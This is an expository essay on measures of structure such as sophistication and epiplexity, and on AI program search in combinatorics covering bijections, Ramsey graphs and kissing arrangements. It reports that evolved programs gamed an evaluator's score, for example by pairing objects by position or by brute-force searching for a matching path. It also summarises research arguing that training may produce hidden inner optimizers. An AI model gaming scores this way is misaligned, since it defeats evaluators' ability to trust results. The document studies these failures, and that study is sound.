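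An object's sophistication can exceed its Kolmogorov complexity by at most *c* bits. Exhaustive search is a short program, so every computable optimum has low sophistication. Yet some of these optima have great logical depth, which seems to contradict this. Antunes and colleagues show that depth and sophistication nearly coincide if we replace each running time with the length of the shortest program that runs at least that long. A tiny program can run for 2<sup>6,561</sup> steps, so exhaustive search adds little depth on this scale. An object is sophisticated only if its shortest descriptions take vastly longer than that to run.

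Sophistication has other problems in practice. Antunes and colleagues prove that for some strings, a small increase in the tolerance *c* lowers sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length. Finzi and colleagues add that, for a typical choice of machine, nobody can prove that any particular string's sophistication exceeds a few thousand bits.

Their own measure, epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), puts a time limit on the reader. It considers programs *P* that assign probabilities to data and run within a time limit *T*, and it picks the one that gives the shortest total description:

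$$P^* = \arg\min_P \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

This is the minimum description length principle with a time limit. The length of *P*\* is the epiplexity, and the second term, evaluated at *P*\*, is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity thus measures the part of the description that a reader with limited time can use as a model, and the entropy measures the part that still looks random. Finzi and colleagues prove that *n* bits of output from a pseudorandom generator have entropy close to *n* and epiplexity close to a constant.

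Nobody can search all programs for *P*\*, so epiplexity is estimated by training a neural network on the data. The estimate is the total number of extra bits the network needs, compared with the finished network, to encode each piece of data when it first sees it. This total is small for random data, because the network never improves, and for very simple data, because it finishes improving almost at once. The total is large only when the network improves steadily over a long period of training.

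### Rule 30

Rule 30 is a good test for these measures. It updates a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At each step, a cell takes its left neighbor's old value, but flips it if the cell itself or its right neighbor was 1. If the row starts with a single 1, that cell takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and continues with no visible pattern.

Silva's 74.5-bit program for the first 500 of these values stores the cells in a 512-bit word, updates them with bitwise operations and reads off one bit at each step. A few thousand steps of running time would add only about 12 bits in Levin's measure. A reader of the program knows how to compute the next value but can't tell from the code whether ones are more common than zeros in the long run, or whether the sequence ever starts to repeat.

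Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells becomes after 48 updates. For Rule 30, the models made no progress. For Rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, they quickly learned almost everything. For Rule 54, they kept improving throughout training. Each rule takes eight bits to specify, so the length of the rule can't explain the difference.

The table compares the measures on several kinds of data. For the two rules, the starting rows are given.

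| Data | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Sophistication | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "01" repeated | low | low | low | low | low |
| Fair coin tosses | high | low | low | high | low |
| An optimum with no short, fast program | low | high | low | high | low |
| Rule 30 | low | low | low | high | low |
| Rule 54 | low | low | low | medium | high |

Only epiplexity picks out Rule 54. The models presumably learned about patterns that emerge when the rule runs but are hard to see in the rule itself. Finzi and colleagues compare this to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its code and the rules of chess are short, but training left it with megabytes of knowledge about tactics and about openings that no one would have learned from reading the code.

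Epiplexity is of limited use for judging a program search, however. It applies to a source of data, and a network can't learn much from a single cap set. A high value also shows only that a *network* learned structure, and people may not be able to read that structure in the network's weights.

### Bijections that explain nothing

The clearest experimental evidence is in *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (Brown, He and colleagues, 2025). A bijection pairs the members of two sets so that each has exactly one partner. Mathematicians usually already know that the two sets are the same size, and they want a bijection because a good one shows why they are.

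Brown and colleagues used OpenEvolve on three problems about Dyck paths. A Dyck path runs from the bottom left corner of a square grid to the top right in steps north and east, without going below the diagonal. A 4-by-4 grid has 14 such paths. The evaluator ran each program on all objects of a small size and averaged three numbers: the share of outputs that belonged to the target set, the share of the target set that the program reached, and the share of outputs that were distinct.

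Some programs got high scores by listing both sets in full and pairing the members at the same position in each list. This method is short and works for every size. It can also be fast for many kinds of grid paths, because a standard counting method gives a path's position in the list without generating the list. A program like that would satisfy every formal requirement for a simple and general solution, but it would contain no information about how the two sets are related.

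To stop this, Brown and colleagues told the models not to generate all the objects. They also added a language model as a judge and instructed it to give a score of zero to programs that paired objects by position. The judge checked whether the code matched its description. It also rated simplicity, giving high marks to intuitive programs that revealed a structural connection and low marks to convoluted ones with many special cases. These ratings counted toward the program's final score.

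The measures stopped pairing by position, but another shortcut appeared in the hardest problem, which was open at the time. The problem asked for a bijection from Dyck paths to Dyck paths that exchanges two numerical properties, area and bounce. The search started from a published map that works for eight of the 14 paths on a 4-by-4 grid. It eventually produced a program that computed the area of the given path and then ran a breadth-first search for a path with that bounce. The program scored nearly perfectly, although Brown and colleagues say that any mathematician would reject it at once. Because there were only 14 paths to search, a penalty for running time would not have caught it either.

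The language model judge was unreliable. When Brown and colleagues had it rate the same program several times, its scores covered the whole possible range. If they gave its scores little weight, useless programs survived, and if they gave them a lot, programs that got high ratings by chance misled the search. They suggest using language models only to filter out obvious cheating.

A program can also score almost perfectly without cheating and still be far from an explanation. In another problem, the target was the set of permutations with no three entries in decreasing order. For permutations of four things, the best program reached 13 of the 14 in the set, but it did so by mapping onto a smaller family of permutations. No run found the full bijection.

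The search did succeed on one problem, and the result shows what the other programs lacked. The task was to turn paths on a 2*n*-by-2*n* grid that avoid the diagonal points (1,1), (3,3), (5,5) and so on into Dyck paths. These paths may go below the diagonal. After 60 rounds, OpenEvolve found a known bijection:

1. Cut the path where it first returns to the diagonal. Remove the first and last steps of the first piece, and call what remains *X*. If the piece was below the diagonal, also swap north and east in *X*.
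2. Apply the whole procedure to the rest of the path, and call the result *R*.
3. If the first piece was above the diagonal, output north, *X*, east, *R*. If it was below, output north, *R*, east, *X*.

On a 2-by-2 grid, for example, the path east, east, north, north becomes north, east, north, east. The procedure is reversible because the path can return to the diagonal only at even points, so *X* always has an odd number of north steps and *R* an even number. We can therefore tell the two parts apart in the output and undo the steps. Pairing by position also gives a perfect bijection, but without an explanation like this one.

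### Programs that search for the answer

Brown and colleagues suggest that evolving programs that *search* for bijections might work better than evolving the bijections themselves. AlphaEvolve's search mode already does this for other problems, and one call to the language model can produce a program that tests millions of objects. Search mode gets better scores than asking for constructions directly, and Georgiev and colleagues used it whenever they didn't need a construction that people could interpret or generalize.

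Georgiev and colleagues concede that the evolved programs "can not easily be interpreted". The final object often comes from a chain of programs, with broad searches at the start and specialized refinements near the end, so no single program accounts for it. A complete description must include the whole chain. If 20 programs of 5,000 characters each contributed, the description would take 800,000 bits, far more than most of the objects themselves require.

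Even when a program gives no insight into its output, people can study the output itself, and sometimes that is enough. One construction from search mode, for the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture, inspired a separate mathematical paper. The insight there came from looking at the construction, as it would have after a direct search, so the argument that programs are easier to read than their outputs did not apply.

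A preference for short descriptions might encourage search inside trained AI systems. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) argues that a training process that favors compact solutions may produce a system that runs its own search, because describing how to look for good actions takes less information than listing them all. For example, a list of every turn in a very long maze is long, but a general maze-solving method is short, so selection for short programs could yield a solver for all mazes even if training involved only one. This matters for safety because the system might search for something other than what its designers wanted. The paper suggests that a penalty on running time would work against such systems. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, a forum post, disputes the main argument, pointing out that today's networks have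 far more parameters than they need, so training doesn't create the pressure for compactness that the argument requires.

### A construction without a reason

Even a compact construction that does no searching can leave the main question open. FunSearch's starting function for cap sets selects the vectors that contain no 2. These vectors form a cap set in every dimension, because three numbers that are each 0 or 1 add up to a multiple of 3 only if they are all equal. Three of these vectors can therefore add up to zero modulo 3 only if they are the same vector.

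A computer can verify in moments that the set of 512 vectors contains no lines by checking, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that the one vector that would complete a line is missing. Mathematicians also have an explicit construction with visible symmetries, but neither the construction nor the check explains why 512 vectors fit when earlier methods stopped at 496. As of January 2026, Ellenberg and colleagues still had no satisfying explanation.

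Williamson sees this kind of gap as part of a longer trend in which proofs provide less understanding. He mentions a 200-terabyte computer-generated proof about Pythagorean triples. The size of that proof makes it hard to understand, but the cap set example shows that the gap can remain even when everything fits on a page.

The hypercube program gave much more insight, but Williamson and his colleagues still needed several days to "decompile" it. The program outputs only the two permutations at the ends of the interval, so reversing binary digits describes only those two. Explaining why the interval is a hypercube requires understanding the permutations in between, and the mathematicians had to find that explanation themselves.

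## Problems whose best solution has no short and fast description

On some well-known problems, the best results come from random choices or from making a regular object less regular. The FunSearch team believes that most problems people care about have structured solutions, but the usual examples are a biased sample.

### A biased sample of examples

Georgiev and colleagues illustrate the case for program search with the Hoffman–Singleton graph, which has the most edges possible on 50 vertices without cycles of length three or four. It is easy to describe. The graph consists of five pentagons and five pentagrams, with each group numbered from 0 to 4 and the corners of each shape numbered from 0 to 4. Edges join corner *j* of pentagon *h* to corner *hi* + *j* (modulo 5) of pentagram *i*.

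But 50 is an unusual number of vertices. A graph with *n* vertices and no such cycles has at most *n*√(*n* − 1)/2 edges, which is 175 for *n* = 50. Hoffman and Singleton proved in 1960 that, apart from trivial cases, a graph can reach this bound only if *n* is 5, 10, 50 or 3,250, and nobody knows whether a graph with 3,250 vertices does. For any other number of vertices, the example would have been less elegant. Even with 50 vertices, a compact Python program that generates the edges takes about 134 characters, or 1,070 bits, while listing the edges takes only 720 bits.

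A similar bias affects which problems have known answers. The kissing number in *n* dimensions is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. Mathematicians know it exactly only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (Takhanov, Assylbekov and Yun, 2026) points out that the answers in dimensions 8 and 24 rely on two exceptionally symmetric lattices. Proving that an arrangement is the best requires an upper bound equal to its number of spheres, and exceptional symmetry makes such a match more likely. In dimension 12, the kissing number is known only to lie between 841 and 1,355, and the best arrangement may or may not be symmetric.

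A fairer test would choose a list of problems before anyone knew their solutions. EinsteinArena, a public platform where AI agents work on open problems, comes somewhat closer to this. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 problems, and by May 2026 the agents had improved the records on 11 of them. Five of the 11 improvements changed the record by less than 0.002%. For example, the score for packing 21 circles into a rectangle rose from 2.365832133 to 2.365832255. Gains this small probably come from adjusting coordinates, not from discovering a new rule. The list is also not a random sample, because the organizers preferred problems that are quick to score.

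### Ramsey graphs

A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to each other, and an independent set is one in which no two are joined. Every large enough graph contains a clique or an independent set of size *k*. The challenge is to find graphs with as many vertices as possible that contain neither.

In 1947 Paul Erdős showed that coin tosses do this well. Take *N* vertices and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to join them. Any particular *k* vertices form *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, and the chance that all the tosses agree is 2<sup>1−*k*(*k*−1)/2</sup>. By the union bound, the chance that this happens anywhere in the graph is at most

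$$\binom{N}{k}\, 2^{1-k(k-1)/2} \le \frac{N^k}{k!}\, 2^{1-k(k-1)/2}$$

If *N* = 2<sup>*k*/2</sup>, the right-hand side equals 2<sup>1+*k*/2</sup>/*k*!, which is less than 1 for every *k* from 3 on. Some graph of this size must therefore avoid both patterns, and in fact nearly all do. For *k* = 20 and *N* = 1,024, fewer than one graph in 10<sup>15</sup> contains either one. Listing such a graph takes 523,776 bits, one for each pair, and by the counting argument hardly any of these graphs have a much shorter description.

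Mathematicians have tried for decades to replace the coin tosses with a rule that produces an explicit graph. *Two-Source Dispersers for Polylogarithmic Entropy and Improved Ramsey Graphs* (2015) calls a graph explicit if an efficient algorithm can tell from the labels of two vertices whether they are joined, which is close to having a short and fast description. Erdős's random graphs on *N* vertices avoid cliques and independent sets of size 2 log<sub>2</sub> *N*. The best explicit graphs, from Li's *Two Source Extractors for Asymptotically Optimal Entropy, and (Many) More* (2023), only avoid those of size (log *N*)<sup>*C*</sup> for some constant *C*. They were still the best in November 2026, according to Li's *Asymptotically Optimal Two Source Extractors for Arbitrary Constant Entropy Rate* (2026). Erdős offered $100 for an explicit construction in which the number of vertices grows exponentially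 with *k*, the size of the cliques and independent sets avoided, and nobody has found one.

Li's graphs come from a long chain of computer science techniques, and the gap is wider for rules that fit in a sentence or two. *An improved algebraic construction for Ramsey numbers* (Ihringer and Mattheus, 2026) improves on the classical rule of this type, and ChatGPT 5.6 supplied the first version of the construction. The vertices are the points of a finite geometry, and a single equation determines which to join. For *k* = 65,536, the best choice of parameters gives a graph with about 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> vertices. Coin tosses give a graph with 2<sup>32,768</sup> vertices, a number with almost 10,000 digits.

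Short programs for good Ramsey graphs may still exist despite this gap. For example, a program could join two vertices whenever the SHA-256 hash of their labels is even. This program is short and fast, and its graph is almost certainly as good as a random one. A computer could check this for small *k*, but nobody knows how to prove it for every *k*, because the graph lacks a regularity that people can use in a proof.

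The largest possible graphs may also be more structured than random ones. *Retained-Set Descent for Diagonal Ramsey Numbers* (2026) proves that for large *k* every graph with 3.69507<sup>*k*</sup> vertices contains a clique or independent set of size *k*. Random graphs avoid both only up to about 1.414<sup>*k*</sup> vertices, so much larger graphs that avoid both may exist. In small cases, structured graphs are much larger than the random argument guarantees. The largest graph with no clique or independent set of size 4 has 17 vertices, numbered from 0 to 16 and joined when their difference is a square modulo 17. Erdős's argument guarantees only six vertices.

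For somewhat larger cases, the evidence points the other way. *Small Ramsey numbers in Lean* (Kejriwal, 2026) reports that searches that used little compute, through several families of graphs including highly symmetric ones called Cayley graphs, did not improve any published bound. Two months earlier, *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers* (Cremer, 2026) had improved two bounds by adding vertices to published graphs and removing the oversized cliques and independent sets this created by local search, using code that an AI agent wrote. The largest known graph with no clique of size 6 and no independent set of size 8 went from 133 vertices to 134, and the one for sizes 8 and 10 went from 342 to 344.

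### A rule combined with random choices

*Off-diagonal Ramsey numbers* (Bradač, May 2026), a breakthrough, used both structure and chance to study graphs that avoid cliques of a fixed size *s* and independent sets of a growing size *t*. The number of vertices grows roughly as a power of *t*, and the table compares the exponents that different methods achieve.

| Clique size *s* | Explicit rule | Random graph | Rule plus random selection |
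|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |

The exponents in the last column are the largest possible. Bradač builds a large graph from a finite geometry and keeps a random subset of its vertices. His argument gave an exponent of *s* − 2, and an internal OpenAI model improved it to *s* − 1. Purely random constructions are unlikely to exceed the exponent in the random column.

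Explicit rules have also improved recently, but much less. *Polynomial families of incident flags and explicit off-diagonal Ramsey graphs* (2026) describes the construction that gives the figure for *s* = 4. For *s* = 5, Kandasamy, Zhou and Segal raised the exponent from 1.67 to 1.75 in *Improved Explicit and Algorithmic Lower Bounds for r(5,t)* (2026), and their deterministic algorithm gets close to 1.82. "In an ideal world I would just tell you, look, here's a graph," Bradač told Macdonald in *Mathematicians are closing in on the hidden order inside chaos* (2026), but he added that nobody knows how to do this.

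Bradač's graphs are compressible even though they contain random choices. Recording which 1,000 vertices were chosen from a million takes about 11,400 bits, while listing an arbitrary graph on 1,000 vertices takes 499,500. A program search limited to rules without random choices would miss such graphs, and so would a direct search that started from random graphs.

### Packings that improved when they became less symmetric

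From 1967 until recently, the best known kissing arrangements in dimensions 17 to 21 were cross sections of the 24-dimensional one. Cohn and Li (2024) beat all five in *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions*. In dimensions 19 to 21, the simplest cases, the old arrangement has vectors with two entries of ±2 and zeros elsewhere, and vectors with eight entries of ±1, an even number of minus signs, and zeros elsewhere. Every vector has squared length 8, and the spheres don't overlap as long as the inner product of any two vectors is at most 4.

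Cohn and Li used an odd number of minus signs instead, which gives the same number of vectors but leaves larger gaps. In 20 dimensions, one candidate to add is the vector whose entries all equal √(8/20), or about 0.632. Its inner product with an old vector that has eight entries of +1 is 8 × 0.632 = 5.06, so it doesn't fit in the old arrangement. In the new arrangement, at least one of the eight entries is −1, so the inner product is at most 6 × 0.632 = 3.79 and the vector fits. Other vectors that differ from it in their signs also fit. An error-correcting code picks out 2,048 of these vectors that don't overlap, which raises the record from 17,400 to 19,448.

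The old arrangement belongs to a lattice, where the sum of any two vectors is another lattice vector. The new one lacks this property, but its description is hardly longer, because "odd" replaces "even" and a short rule produces the extra vectors. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that the most symmetric object is the best, but not against the idea that good objects have short programs. Cohn and Li doubt that their arrangements are optimal and presume that the best ones will require a different idea.

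In dimension 12 the improvement relied more on numerical search. The record of 840 vectors had stood since 1971. Takhanov and colleagues kept 720 vectors of a known arrangement fixed and found that many of the others could move continuously, which gives infinitely many arrangements of 840. A numerical optimizer started from these arrangements and found one with 841 vectors. They published the result as a table of inner products rather than a rule for constructing the vectors.

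In dimension 11, by contrast, a numerical search that made no use of rules led to a structure that people hadn't known about. AlphaEvolve had raised the record from 592 to 593 vectors, and agents on EinsteinArena then reduced the overlaps in an arrangement of 594 until they had almost vanished. One agent noticed that most of the inner products were close to whole numbers, and rounding them produced an exact solution. According to Bianchi and colleagues, the arrangements of 594 to 600 vectors all share the same highly structured set of 496. The agents then searched a larger family of algebraic arrangements and reached 604.

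### An experiment that varies regularity

These examples differ in many ways besides regularity. Clune, Stanley and colleagues (2011) varied regularity directly in *On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity*. They evolved neural networks with two kinds of encoding. In the direct encoding, the genome stores each connection weight as a separate number. In the generative encoding, HyperNEAT, the genome stores a small function that takes the positions of two neurons and returns the weight between them, much as a FunSearch priority function takes a vector and returns a number.

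One task was to match a target network in which a chosen share of the weights had the same value and the rest were random. Another was to copy each input bit to an assigned output, where the assignments followed a spatial pattern to varying degrees. The third was to make a simulated four-legged robot walk. Giving some joints their own random errors made this task less regular.

HyperNEAT did much better than direct encoding on the regular versions of the tasks, but its advantage shrank as the tasks became less regular. On the least regular versions of the artificial tasks, direct encoding matched or beat it. When a function gives similar weights to similar positions, changing one weight without affecting others is difficult.

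The researchers also tested HybrID, a hybrid that runs HyperNEAT first, then copies all the weights into a direct encoding and evolves them one at a time. It matched HyperNEAT on regular problems and beat it on problems with some irregularity. *HybrID* (2009), an earlier paper on the method, reported improvements of up to 40%. The experiments used small networks and random mutations, so a language model's programs could lose their advantage at a quite different point. Still, the experiments show that the same preference for regularity can help or hurt depending on the problem.

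### Rules with corrections

When no compact and fast rule reaches the optimum, a program search may settle for a regular object that scores worse. This may be why FunSearch fell short of PatternBoost on the isosceles-triangle problem. Or the search can keep improving the score by adding exceptions and stored values, much as HybrID does in its second stage. In the terms of minimum description length, the resulting program is a code in two parts:

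$$L = L(\text{rule}) + L(\text{corrections} \mid \text{rule})$$

Suppose the best graph for some problem has 100 vertices and no obvious pattern. Listing whether each of its 4,950 pairs of vertices is connected takes 4,950 bits. Suppose also that a rule of 600 bits, or 75 characters, gets all but 50 of the pairs right. It takes about 12 bits to record how many pairs are wrong and 399 to record which ones, so the rule and its corrections take about 1,010 bits, a fifth of the length of the list. With 500 wrong pairs, the total is about 2,940 bits. The total reaches the length of the list when the rule gets about 1,470 pairs wrong, or 30%.

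Each of the 50 corrections takes about eight bits. A new clause of ten characters takes 80 bits, so it has to replace about a dozen corrections to reduce the total length. A search that minimized total length would therefore end up with general clauses for common patterns and stored values for the rest.

The comparison is harder when the search has a score instead of a target. If 411 bits of corrections raise the score from 90 to 96, each extra point requires about 69 bits. The corrections are worth adding if someone values a point at 100 bits, but not if they value it at 50. FunSearch never makes this comparison because it uses length only to choose among programs with equal scores.

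*Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (Kamenetsky, November 2026) uses such a mixture. It starts from the 52,416,000 shortest vectors of a 48-dimensional lattice and adds points using a set of lines through these vectors. Kamenetsky enlarged this set from 7,077 to 7,193 lines by local search, which improved the record in all 13 dimensions by between 232 and 159,220 points. Choosing 7,193 lines out of 26,208,000 takes about 95,000 bits, or 12 kilobytes, so the irregular part of the description is tiny compared with a list of all the points.

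Corrections usually help at only one size, so scoring many sizes favors rules. If no good rule exists, however, it mostly lowers the scores.

### Signs to look for during a search

It is useful to monitor the length of the best program, including its constants. The search is probably finding better rules if the score keeps rising while the length stays about the same, and adding corrections if every gain needs another branch or constant. Evolved programs also grow for other reasons, so it helps to delete unused code and round the constants before measuring length.

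Testing the program on new sizes is more informative. A gain should often carry over if it comes from a better rule, but should disappear if it comes from stored exceptions. In the hypercube search, for example, testing a second size showed that `n//3` was the wrong rule.

A short local search from the program's output can reveal irregular improvements, such as the changes to a few elements that raised the score of Cremer's graphs. If no small change helps, the object may be optimal, or every improvement may require many changes at once. Comparing the program's output with random objects also takes little compute, and on Ramsey problems with large *k* it would quickly show that a simple rule performs badly.

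If solutions from independent runs share a rare symmetry, as FunSearch's collections of 792 vectors did, structure probably made them easier to find. In dimension 12, by contrast, mathematicians already knew at least 1,579 different arrangements of 840 spheres before Takhanov and colleagues found infinitely many. So many equally good solutions suggest that parts of the object can vary freely, which a numerical search can exploit. Checking numerical solutions for values close to whole numbers or simple fractions, as the agents did in dimension 11, is also worthwhile.

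None of these signs can prove that a short and fast program doesn't exist. Silva found that his system sometimes failed because a short program lay outside the part of the space it could search, and sometimes because it ran out of time. He also proved a more general limit, which assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. If they exist, there is a family of sequences that all have short, fast programs, but any polynomial-time search method will miss the programs for almost all of them.
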